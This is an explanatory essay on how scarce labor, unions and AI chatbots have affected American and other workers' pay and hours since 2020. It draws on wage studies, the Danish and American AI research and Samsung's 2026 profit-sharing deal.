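Unions usually grew when workers were hard to find, so American history has few periods that show how scarce labor affects pay without unions. After the pandemic, though, employers were short of staff and few workers belonged to unions. Pay for the lowest-paid workers rose faster than it had in decades, then stopped growing once employers slowed their hiring.

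### Low pay after 2020

Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, used the government's monthly household survey to track hourly pay from 2015 to mid-2023. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the 10th-percentile wage, which a tenth of workers earn less than, rose 7.2 percent after adjusting for regional prices, even though inflation was the highest in about forty years. The 90th-percentile wage, which nine tenths of workers earn less than, fell 0.5 percent.

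The gap between the two wages widened by 28.6 log points from 1979 to 2019 (a log point is close to one percent when changes are small). It then narrowed by 8.6 points in three and a half years, reversing 30 percent of the increase. This narrowing was a little over a third as large as the one in the 1940s, during the Great Compression. In 2020, David Autor had predicted that pay at the bottom would stagnate.

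Workers under 40 with no more than a high school diploma gained the most. The pay gap between white and Black workers widened from 17 to 26 log points between 1980 and 2018, then narrowed by 8 points over the next five years.

Pay figures slightly overstate how much the gap between lower-paid and better-paid workers narrowed, because better-paid workers were more likely to get the option of working from home, which workers value at about 8 percent of pay.

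### How much minimum wages contributed

Between 2015 and 2019, low pay was already catching up with middle pay, but only in the 29 states (and Washington, D.C.) with a minimum wage above the federal one. Unemployment was also falling in the other 21 states, but the gap between low and middle pay did not narrow there. When one state's minimum wage rose 10 percent more than another's, its 10th-percentile wage rose about 4 percent more.

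After 2020, the same difference in minimum wages was associated with only about 1.3 percent more pay at the 10th percentile. Low pay rose sharply relative to middle pay in both groups of states, and slightly more in those that kept the federal minimum. Minimum wages therefore explain much of the narrowing gap between low and middle pay before the pandemic but little of it afterwards, probably because many employers already had to pay more than the minimum to hire anyone.

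Minimum wages still raised pay over a longer period. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, the economist Arindrajit Dube compares restaurants in states that raised their minimum wages with those in states that didn't. From 2013 to 2023–2025, average restaurant pay rose about 7.7 percent more in the states that raised their minimums, while restaurant jobs per person changed by almost the same amount in both groups.

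### Why quitting mattered

Autor and colleagues think pay rose for low-wage workers because they could quit more easily. Suppose 1 percent of workers leave their jobs each month for reasons unrelated to pay, and another 2 percent get an offer from another employer. At the lowest-paying firm every offer is an improvement, so 3 percent of the staff leave each month. At a firm that pays more than nine in ten of its rivals do, only one offer in ten is an improvement, so 1.2 percent leave. If offers become twice as common, the lowest-paying firm loses 5 percent a month and the better-paying one 1.4 percent, so low pay becomes much more expensive for the employer.

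In the monopsony formula, e has risen, so a firm that cuts pay by 1 percent loses more of its workers than before. In the paper's model, this narrows pay differences between firms. If one firm is half as productive as another, the ratio of its pay to the other's is one half to the power 1/(1 + e). The less productive firm pays 79 percent as much as the other when e is 2 and 87 percent as much when e is 4.

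Wages grew faster in states with tighter labor markets. Autor and colleagues measured tightness by combining the unemployment rate with the rate at which people moved directly between jobs. When a state's labor market was one standard deviation tighter than usual, pay grew about 5 percentage points a year faster for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and about 2 points faster for everyone else.

Compared with 2015–2019, pay growth among young workers without college improved by 1.31 log points a year relative to everyone else's, and bigger raises for people who changed jobs account for all of that improvement. People who stayed with the same employer generally lost ground to inflation. This is good evidence against crediting unions, because union contracts raise the pay of people who stay, as do raises that employers give to keep a union out. However, the paper doesn't compare union and nonunion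 workers.

The direct evidence on quitting is weaker. Young workers without college became more likely to leave low-paying industries, and their quits responded more strongly to pay, but most of the estimated increases in that response could be due to chance. Autor and colleagues could follow job changes reliably for only about three months at a time, and had to use an industry's typical pay instead of what each employer paid.

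Some of the raises may also have come from higher output, since Autor and colleagues think that many workers moved to more productive firms. Such raises need not reduce profits. The labor share has since fallen to its lowest recorded level, so the tight market narrowed pay differences among workers without lastingly increasing workers' overall share of income.

### What happened when hiring slowed

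Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, finds that most of the narrowing of wage differences had survived through November 2025. The narrowing looks larger after adjusting for the age, education and sex of the workforce. But the 10th-percentile wage hardly grew in 2025 after inflation.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* puts that year's change at −0.3 percent. Its yearly figures go back to 1979, which makes it possible to see what became of earlier gains. The table shows the total change in real hourly pay over each period:

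| Period | Labor market | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | mostly slack | −14.4% | −1.3% | 11.8% |
| 1996–2001 | tight | 14.7% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| 2001–2014 | mostly slack | 0.8% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| 2014–2019 | tightening | 12.9% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| 2019–2024 | tight from 2021, then easing | 15.3% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 2024–2025 | loosening | −0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

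Low-paid workers kept their late-1990s gains, but then got almost no raise for thirteen years while the best-paid workers pulled further ahead. If the pattern repeats, workers at the bottom will keep most of their post-2020 gains in dollars, but their pay will slowly fall relative to everyone else's. Productivity was also growing fast in the late 1990s and the federal minimum wage rose, so the period does not isolate the effect of scarce labor.

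The total gain also looks small next to productivity growth. The institute calculates that the 10th-percentile wage would have been $21.04 an hour in 2025, rather than $14.56, if it had grown as fast as productivity since 1979.

Since then, low unemployment has not been enough to raise pay. Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (September)* (2026) reports that unemployment was about 4.2 percent in September 2026, lower than a year earlier, but that hourly pay had grown at a yearly rate of only 2.4 percent over the previous three months. Chinn's *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (2026) shows that typical weekly earnings fell after inflation in the third quarter. Raises were larger in the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026), which follows the same people for a year. The median raise in August was 4.1 percent before inflation, 5.0 percent for people who had changed jobs and 3.6 percent for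 those who hadn't.

The most likely explanation is that unemployment was low because employers were laying off few people, while few employers were competing for new staff. The share of jobs that were unfilled fell from 7.5 percent in March 2022 to 4 percent in December 2025 and had recovered only to 4.6 percent by October 2026, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). The typical raise for changing jobs fell from 20 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in July 2025, according to Bank of America Institute figures cited by Fortune (2025). Workers who hear of few better jobs can't credibly threaten to leave, even if their current jobs are fairly secure. This supports Autor and colleagues' account, in which job offers drive the raises. It also means the unemployment rate is a poor guide to workers' bargaining position.

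### When employers found other workers or machines

Between 1921 and 1924 the United States set quotas that cut immigration from much of Europe. If scarce labor raises pay, wages should have risen in the places that had relied on those immigrants.

Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* by comparing areas according to where their immigrants had come from. The quotas differed by country, so some areas lost far more newcomers than others. U.S.-born workers in the areas that lost the most did no better than those elsewhere.

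City employers replaced the missing Europeans with Americans from other parts of the country and with immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Farmers switched to methods that used more machinery and fewer workers. Mining, which had depended heavily on immigrants, shrank.

Machines can put a ceiling on pay. Suppose a harvester costs a farmer $1,000 a season and does the work of two hired hands. The farmer will pay each hand at most $500 a season, however scarce hands become, because above that the harvester costs less.

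It is less certain that U.S.-born workers lost from the quotas. An earlier version of the study found that their earnings fell, and a 2020 version found that some moved into lower-ranked occupations, but the published paper concludes only that they did not benefit. Comparing areas can also miss a nationwide gain. If workers left Ohio farms for Cleveland factories, pay might have risen in both places, and the comparison would show no difference. The people who moved may have gained too.

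During the First World War, when immigration also collapsed, factory hours fell and real pay rose. Employers had urgent orders to fill and little time to find substitutes. The immigration quotas lasted for years, which gave employers time to adjust. Cutting the number of workers therefore seems to help those who remain mainly when demand is strong and employers can't quickly replace the missing workers with other people or machines.

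### Who shares the gain from a patent

Workers can also get a share of a gain because their own employer would find them hard to replace, even when labor in general is not scarce. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Who Profits from Patents?*, using American patent applications linked to the tax records of firms and their workers.

A valuable patent raises what a firm earns per worker without changing what its rivals pay, so in the simplest competitive market the firm's wages would not change. Because firms that win patents may be growing faster anyway, Kline and colleagues compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. They focused on patents likely to be valuable, judging by how the stock market had reacted to similar ones.

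Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a valuable patent brought in. The share was roughly twice as high for those who had been at the firm since the year it applied for the patent. Men and workers in the top half of the pay range got most of the gain and became more likely to stay. The firms hired more people, but starting pay did not rise.

Pay therefore responds to a single firm's success, contrary to the simplest competitive model. But the money went to experienced staff who would have been hard to replace, while new hires got the going rate, much like the worker bargaining alone in the earlier example. The results are a poor guide to what an ordinary worker would get from a new technology that every firm can buy, because competition would pass more of that gain to customers and might also raise wages elsewhere.

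### Who decides whether labor is scarce

Garcia and Glasner (2026) report in *The Chart that Explains Work in America* that unemployment was above 5 percent in 324 of the 524 months of American wage data since December 1982, or 62 percent. Nearly all the broad wage growth of the past three decades came during stretches of at least three years when unemployment was lower. They add that low unemployment is not always enough to raise pay, since real wages fell over the past year. Workers who depend on a tight labor market have therefore had long waits between raises.

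Governments influence how long workers wait for a tight labor market. A central bank that raises interest rates makes borrowing more expensive, so firms invest and hire less. Public spending has the opposite effect, and immigration rules change how many people are looking for work. The Economic Policy Institute credits policymakers with the fast recovery from the pandemic and blames tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs for the weaker market of 2025. Its case rests mostly on timing, and the job market had been cooling since 2022, before any of those measures. If deportations did make low-paid workers scarcer in 2025, their pay did not rise as a result, which is consistent with what happened after the immigration quotas of the 1920s.

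Pandemic aid may have strengthened workers more directly. Most rich countries paid employers to keep their staff, while the United States mainly let firms lay people off and gave the workers larger unemployment benefits and stimulus checks. Autor and colleagues suspect that losing a job weakened workers' ties to their old employers, and that the extra cash let them hold out for a better job, much as strike pay helps strikers hold out. They could not separate these effects from those of the worker shortage. Other research found that the larger benefits only modestly changed how quickly unemployed people found jobs.

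Keeping labor scarce can also raise prices. In the states Autor and colleagues studied, a one-standard-deviation increase in labor market tightness was associated with pay growth 3.4 percentage points faster and inflation 1.6 points higher. Workers still gained purchasing power, but retirees on fixed incomes would have lost it. DeLong (2026) warns in *When Median Take-Home Pay Packets Only Rise Once a Generation* that fear of inflation could stop governments from letting the economy run that hot again, and that typical pay might then stagnate indefinitely.

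Tight labor markets are only partly a form of workers' power. Employers, savers and workers want different interest rates and immigration rules, and organized groups are more likely to be heard. Unions campaign for full employment, so weaker unions may mean fewer tight markets. Yet unions were weak during the tight markets of the late 1990s, the late 2010s and 2021–2022, though the last of these owed a lot to the pandemic. Tight labor markets can evidently occur without strong unions, but workers may need some political influence to sustain them.

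### What evidence would settle it

Linked records of employers and workers would allow a better test than household surveys. Researchers could compare union and nonunion workers within one industry, such as hotels or warehousing, in places where jobs were equally easy to find. They would need to follow both groups from 2019 until well after the market loosened, separate people who changed jobs from people who stayed, and account for multiyear union contracts, which delay raises in a boom.

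If nonunion workers gained as much as union workers and kept those gains, scarce labor would be enough to raise pay without unions, at least for a while. If nonunion workers got raises only by changing jobs, and those raises then eroded while union pay held up, unions would matter mostly for making gains last. The firms' records would also show whether the raises came out of profits, higher prices or higher output per worker. The post-2020 studies don't establish which, and that matters most for judging whether workers were getting a larger share of what they produced.

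## Whether AI's early gains have reached pay and hours

AI chatbots spread through offices as the post-pandemic hiring boom faded, and few of the American workers who adopted them belonged to a union. The most careful study of the chatbots' effect on pay and working hours found no change in either. Weaker studies have produced conflicting results on pay and suggest that hours may have increased.

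### Chatbot users in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matches Danish workers' survey answers about their AI use with official records of what employers paid them. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The pay records run to December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

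Chatbots were already common by then. Where the employer had done nothing to promote them, 41 percent of workers had tried one at work and 7 percent used one every day. Where the employer encouraged their use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, those shares were 93 and 28 percent, and 19 percent said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

Chatbot users earned more than similar people who didn't use chatbots, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged use and 4 percent if not, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how pay changed for users and nonusers in the same occupation after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and found almost no difference. They could rule out effects larger than 2 percent on either earnings or hours. They found no measurable effect on pay even for daily users or people who said they saved more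 than an hour a day. In the survey, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Comparing users with nonusers would miss a change in pay that reached both. To check for this, Humlum and Vestergaard looked at the 11 occupations together and found that their share of the country's total earnings and hours stayed at 20 percent. That makes a large hidden effect unlikely, though a small one is possible.

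AI users changed occupations more often than nonusers. By December 2024, users' average hours in their newest occupation had risen relative to nonusers' by about 4 percent of a full-time job, roughly as if four more people in every hundred had moved. Most of the extra moves were into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other Danish workers.

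This resembles the American pattern after the pandemic, when raises went mainly to people who changed jobs. It is weaker evidence that AI raised anyone's pay. The 12-point figure compares AI users who switched occupations with all other workers, not with nonusers who also switched, and people often change occupations because the new one pays better. People new to a job may also find a chatbot especially useful, so the move may have led to the AI use.

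### Too little to share, or not shared

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had reported much the same result from records that ended in June 2024. They estimated that chatbots saved users 2.8 percent of their working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and that only 3 to 7 percent of the gain reached their earnings. On a salary of $50,000, the saved time is worth $1,400 a year, of which the worker would receive $42 to $98.

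The 2026 version adds six months of records and rules out only effects above 2 percent, where the 2025 version ruled out effects above 1 percent. The main explanation for the lack of raises also changed, from small gains and little of those gains reaching pay to workplaces absorbing the saved time by reorganizing work. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or free time. Some had new duties, such as checking what the AI had written, and teachers reported having to detect homework that students had generated with AI.

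A result of no measurable raise fits several very different situations:

| Real gain in output per hour | Part passed on to the worker | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all of it | 0.5% |
| 2.8% | half | 1.4% |
| 10% | a tenth | 1.0% |

In the first case there was little to share, and in the last the employer or its customers kept nearly all the gains. The Danish data can't distinguish any of these raises from zero. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know whether the firms that adopted chatbots produced more or earned higher profits, but the financial records available to Humlum and Vestergaard stopped in 2022.

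For the heaviest users, an hour saved out of eight would be a gain of more than 12 percent, which should have shown up in pay if employers had passed it all on. So either these workers overestimated the time they saved, as people have done in experiments, or most of the gain went to someone else. Some may also have been content with easier work at the same pay. Most of these workers have annual pay talks with their employers, and two years allowed only about two rounds, so part of the gain may not have reached pay yet.

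### Longer days in American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that Americans in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours. They used a government survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks, with 124,385 respondents between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology industry. They estimated each occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or assist with, by having an OpenAI model compare its task list with the text of AI patents.

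Their main comparison is between an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th. Over the two decades, people in the more exposed occupation worked about 2.25 hours a week longer and had 1.55 hours less leisure. In their comparison of each occupation with itself as its exposure grew, the extra work was 1.15 hours. The time came out of socializing, relaxing and travel, while screen time stayed the same.

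Between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, work in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours a week relative to the less exposed ones, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. The increase in work is too large to be the effect of ChatGPT alone. If one worker in five used it daily, and only those workers changed their hours, each would have had to work almost 19 more hours a week. The estimate comes from two years of data in which each person describes a single day, so other changes between 2022 and 2023 could have affected it. The 1.15-hour estimate is more believable, but it mostly reflects older technology, since the patents it uses include Microsoft's text auto-completion from 2002.

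Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons why AI might lengthen the workday. The first is that higher productivity makes an hour of work worth more, so people may choose to work longer, which is the substitution effect. Hours rose most in occupations where AI mainly helps workers. Hourly pay was also higher in those occupations, by 0.34 percent for each step up a 100-point ranking.

In 2020 many employers began using software to monitor people working at home. Among jobs that people could do remotely, hours rose by about 2.2 a week in those more suited to AI surveillance. Self-employed people in such jobs, who have no boss to watch them, saw no such rise.

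The third reason is that workers' outside options did not improve enough for them to insist on more free time. On Glassdoor, a job-review site, employees in more exposed occupations gave lower ratings for job satisfaction and work-life balance, even though their pay had risen. The fall was less than 1 percent of the average rating, so this is weak evidence. Owners seem to have done better, since companies whose staff were predicted to work an hour longer because of AI earned a return on assets about a quarter of a point higher.

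Hours rose less where workers were in a stronger position. The increase was 0.75 hours smaller where many employers hired for the same occupation. It was 2.9 hours smaller where vacancies were most plentiful, a difference about as large as the average effect of working in an occupation that AI complements. Jiang and colleagues say that longer days were most pronounced in "competitive labor and product markets", but by a competitive labor market they mean one where workers compete for few employers. The increase also tended to be smaller where companies faced weak competition for customers, perhaps because those companies had more profit to share.

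This supports both the growth view's claim that outside options protect workers and the second view's claim that workers without them may get little from new technology. The study did not measure unions. It also stops in 2023, so it covers one year of ChatGPT and none of the much more capable systems that followed.

The Danish and American results on hours may both be right. Danish employers report the hours they pay for, which may leave out the time a salaried worker spends answering messages at night, while a diary can include it.

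### Why studies of pay disagree

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared American occupations in which people had used the chatbot Claude for many of the tasks with those in which they had used it for few. By August 2025, weekly earnings in the half with more Claude use had risen about $89 more than expected, in 2010 prices, a large raise, while unemployment had barely changed. The researchers concluded that AI had made these workers more productive and that employers were paying them more as a result.

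Part of the increase may come from how the survey records high pay. Until April 2024, it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly $2,884. Since then, it has recorded them as earning the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners. If that adds $1,000 to the recorded pay of a tenth of the workers in an occupation, the occupation's average rises by $100 a week, or about $70 in 2010 prices, even if no one gets a raise.

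A tenth is a realistic figure. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses pay data from the same survey, found that 12.4 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations were above the limit before ChatGPT, compared with 0.5 percent in the least exposed quarter. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it, and the sharpest rise in their data came in 2024 and 2025. *Practice Makes Perfect* estimates an effect of −1 to −3 percent on college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and only the larger declines are clearly different from zero.

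Comparing average pay across occupations also mixes raises with changes in who works in them. Suppose an office has eight senior staff on $2,000 a week and two juniors on $1,000. If the juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, average pay goes from $1,800 to $2,000, though nobody got a raise. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid this problem by following the same people over time.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, points the other way. It found that since 2023 real pay had grown 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations that used AI most, with no effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains by holding down wages. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as heavy users, though, so the results for the lowest paid, who seemed to lose most, must rest on a few occupations.

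A Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), includes several economists' objections. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute pointed out that if AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere, which would raise other people's pay and account for part of the gap. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had changed the pay of any industry or group.

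David Autor added that exposure alone can't predict whether pay will rise or fall. Over forty years, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell 32 percent while their pay rose 39 percent, and the number of inventory clerks rose 175 percent while their pay fell 13 percent. Computers took over the simpler accounting tasks and left work that needed more expertise, so fewer people could do it, but they made inventory work easier to learn. An average across exposed occupations could hide such opposite effects.

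### How AI could turn good jobs into bad ones

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) sets out a model in which AI lowers pay without replacing anyone. Employers in the model can see whether the work turned out well but not how hard the worker tried. Suppose careful work always produces $100 of output an hour and costs the worker $20 in effort. Coasting costs $10 in effort but produces the $100 only 80 percent of the time, and nothing otherwise.

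To get careful work, the employer must pay at least $50, and only for good results. At $50, a careful worker comes out $30 ahead after subtracting the effort. A worker who coasts also comes out $30 ahead, because coasting has an 80 percent chance of earning the $50 and takes $10 worth of effort. Fahn and colleagues call this a good job. In a bad job, the employer accepts coasting and pays a flat wage just high enough to keep the worker from leaving.

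If the worker's outside option is worth $25 an hour after accounting for effort, the bad job would pay $35 an hour. Output averages $80 an hour, so the employer would make $45 in profit. The employer makes $50 in profit from the good job, and so offers that job instead.

Now AI makes both kinds of work easier, but coasting more so. The effort cost of coasting falls from $10 to $6, and that of careful work from $20 to $18. Because coasting has become more tempting, the employer would have to pay $60 to get careful work, which would leave $40 in profit. A bad job now pays $31 and leaves $49. The employer switches to the bad job, and both sides end up worse off than before AI. The result depends on the worker's outside option:

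| Outside option | Pay before AI | Pay after AI | Worker's gain after effort | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | $50 (good job) | $28 (bad job) | $30, then $22 | $50, then $52 |
| $25 | $50 (good job) | $31 (bad job) | $30, then $25 | $50, then $49 |
| $45 | $65 (good job) | $63 (good job) | $45, then $45 | $35, then $37 |

An employer who foresaw the $25 case would keep AI out, but chatbots are hard to ban because workers can use their own accounts. In the $22 case, the employer gains $2 and the worker loses $8. If workers could block the technology, as German works councils sometimes can, the employer's gain would be too small to buy their consent.

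In the last row, the worker has good alternatives and has to get more than $60 anyway, so the employer doesn't need to pay extra to prevent coasting and the good job survives. Plentiful vacancies or generous unemployment benefits could therefore protect good jobs. Fahn and colleagues also show how the loss of good jobs could spread. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, which worsens everyone's alternatives and makes bad jobs more attractive to other employers.

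Fahn and colleagues' model depends on AI saving more effort on passable work than on careful work. In experiments in writing and customer support, AI helped the least skilled workers most, which is consistent with this assumption but doesn't establish it. If AI saved more effort on careful work, the incentive wage would fall and good jobs would become easier to sustain. Fahn and colleagues predict that performance pay will shrink and that pay within the same job will become more equal, but they don't test either prediction.

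### Fewer openings for beginners

The strongest sign that AI may be affecting American workers is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations.

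The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does the task for the worker. Employment has held steady or grown in occupations where AI mainly helps the worker. Base pay has not adjusted.

That fits with the flat pay in Denmark. An employer that needs fewer people can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's wages, and studies that track the pay of employed people leave out those who were never hired.

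It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds that the gap persists after excluding technology firms and controlling for exposure to higher interest rates, but narrows after controlling for education. Some of the gap emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Denmark also lost early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces encouraging chatbot use lost no more of these jobs than other workplaces did. Early-career workers' share of employment there fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, and chatbot adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of that. Some employers may have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and comparing adopters with nonadopters would not detect this.

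Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in the United States in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly 2 points higher, but it still had not risen significantly. This is compatible with the payroll figures, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and not count as unemployed.

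Broader figures are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth would have produced. The researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment.

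*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) explains why these totals are so uninformative. If AI had suddenly made work more efficient on the scale the paper assumes, total paid hours would have fallen by 4.6 percent within a year, and no drop close to that has happened. But if firms adopt AI gradually, payrolls look the same for now as they would if AI had no effect. Differences should appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, which is where the ADP study found them.

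The labor share is also a poor guide to whether AI's gains have reached workers. It hit a record low in 2026, and real wages and salaries fell 0.4 percent over the year to June. These would both be expected if owners were keeping the gains from AI, but the labor share had started falling long before chatbots existed, and pay growth had been cooling since the pandemic shortage of workers ended.

### Union and nonunion workplaces

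No published study appears to have compared changes in pay or hours between union and nonunion workplaces that adopted AI. The closest substitute is a comparison of occupations in the Danish data. Central collective agreements set teachers' pay, while software developers and marketing staff have more room to negotiate individually and reported saving more time with AI. Neither group's earnings changed measurably, so the comparison gives no evidence that either form of bargaining let workers claim the gains.

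That is weak evidence about unions. The margins of error for single occupations are wide, and teachers had a smaller gain to claim. People who negotiate their own pay may also belong to a union or work under an agreement that sets minimum terms, so the developers are not a nonunion group in the American sense. The American studies don't settle the question either, because they sort workers by occupation and don't record whether a union contract covers them.

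## What workers have won by bargaining over AI

Workers at Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make memory chips for AI data centers, have won the largest sums from bargaining during the AI boom. Samsung's chip workers expect bonuses worth several years' pay. That money comes from selling chips to the AI industry. Unions that bargained over AI and automation in their own workplaces have mostly protected jobs and pay rates, and have seldom claimed a share of the resulting savings.

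### How Samsung's chip workers got a share of profit

In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to pay employees 10 percent of its operating profit as bonuses for ten years, with no cap. Samsung's chip workers had received no performance bonuses in 2024, after their division lost money, according to Fortune (2026). SK Hynix's bonuses in 2025 were more than three times Samsung's, according to the union. Membership of what became Samsung's largest union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*. That was about 58 percent of the company's 130,000 employees in South Korea.

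The union asked for 15 percent of profit. Two rounds of official mediation failed, one when the union walked out and the other when Samsung rejected a proposal the union had accepted. The labor minister, Kim Young-hoon, brokered a deal on May 20, 2026, a day before an 18-day strike was due to start. About 48,000 workers had been ready to take part. Union members approved the deal with 74 percent in favor.

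| | SK Hynix | Samsung chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operating profit | 10% | 10.5%, plus a cash bonus |
| Length | ten years | ten years |
| Form | half cash, half shares | shares, a third of them sellable at once, a third after one year and a third after two |
| Expected average for 2026 | about 700 million won | about 513 million won |

The SK Hynix average divides a bonus pool of 25 trillion won among about 35,000 employees (Nam 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). Press figures for a typical Samsung bonus ranged from $339,000, an average across chip employees, to $416,000, for some memory-chip workers, who get more than the average. The lower figure is Bloomberg's, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reportedly set to distribute up to $26.6 billion to staff*. It assumes a profit of 330 trillion won, of which workers get 10.5 percent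 in shares and 1.5 percent in cash, or about 40 trillion won in total. Divided among 78,000 chip employees, that is 513 million won each. The higher figure appears in Jin and Kim (2026), *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge*, and is based on a Reuters estimate, given in Quartz (2026), of 626 million won for a memory worker on a salary of 80 million won.

These are forecasts, and the amounts will change with Samsung's profit. By October, estimates for a memory worker had reached 750 million won.

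### Competition or the strike threat

The union's chairman, Choi Seung-ho, said that about 200 workers had left Samsung for SK Hynix in four months. He also told 박 and 권 (2026), in *[단독인터뷰] 국감 서는 삼성 최대노조 최승호, 'N% 성과급' 그 이후를 묻다* that 30 percent of members who answered a union survey had tried to change jobs in the past two or three years, nearly all by applying to SK Hynix. But 200 people is about a quarter of a percent of Samsung's chip division. SK Hynix, with 35,000 employees, could not have hired most of those who wanted to move, so the typical Samsung worker probably could not have gotten one of its better jobs.

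Competition for workers may still have raised pay for those Samsung most feared losing. In March, two months before the strike deadline, the company offered memory workers bonuses of 607 percent of salary, according to minutes obtained by Reuters and described in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung meeting transcripts show memory workers offered incredible 607% bonus worth $477,000*. A worker earning 80 million won would have received 486 million, more than three quarters of what the same worker expected after the May deal. So the final weeks of the strike threat added less to memory workers' 2026 bonuses than the headlines suggest. But the union was already growing fast in March, which may have prompted the offer.

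The strike threat probably mattered more to two other parts of the deal. The formula will last ten years and has no cap, and it covers staff in Samsung's foundry and System LSI units, which make and design other kinds of chips and were losing money. In March the company offered those staff 50 to 100 percent of salary. The deal shares 40 percent of the bonus pool across the whole chip division, whichever unit earned it. In October, 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*, put the resulting bonus in those units at about 240 million won, three times a salary of 80 million. A higher profit forecast explains some of the increase, but an employer bidding for scarce staff seems unlikely to more than triple its offer to people in loss-making units. A union that needed their votes and their support in a strike had a much clearer reason to insist on it. Loss-making units will get less after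 the first year, a concession Choi regrets.

The strike would also have been expensive. Samsung's chip division made a profit of 142.9 trillion won in the first half of 2026, or about 0.8 trillion a day. Eighteen days of that profit is roughly 14 trillion won, a third of the bonus pool, although a strike would not have stopped all production. Samsung also accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, so the government had reason to press for a settlement too.

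Workers in Samsung's consumer division, which makes phones, televisions and appliances, also had unions, but they received only about 6 million won each in shares, little more than 1 percent of the chip workers' average (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). Their division's profit fell from 8 trillion won to 2.1 trillion in a year. Union membership alone did not get them a share of the company's profit. They had no equivalent of SK Hynix to leave for, and the union that led the talks drew most of its members from the chip division.

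Competition and the strike threat both seem to have helped Samsung's workers, but the two were not independent. Workers wanted to leave for SK Hynix because a union had negotiated bonuses there. The case therefore can't show what competition between two nonunion chipmakers would have produced. The right comparison would be bonuses at nonunion memory makers during the same boom.

### A share of a windfall

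The chip workers' gain differs from most of the gains in this history. Samsung's profit rose because AI companies bid up the price of memory, not because each worker produced several times as many chips an hour. The workers also didn't get their share for using AI. Buyers of memory, including Samsung's own consumer division, are paying for the bonuses.

Chip workers also got a fairly small share of a very large sum. They receive 12 cents of each dollar of profit, compared with about 30 cents of each extra dollar from a valuable patent in an American study by Kline and colleagues. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the study covers gains at much smaller firms.

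Samsung will pay the special bonus only if it earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. The most it had earned in a year before 2026 was 58.9 trillion. Base pay rose by an average of only 6.2 percent, so if memory prices collapse, workers will lose most of their gain.

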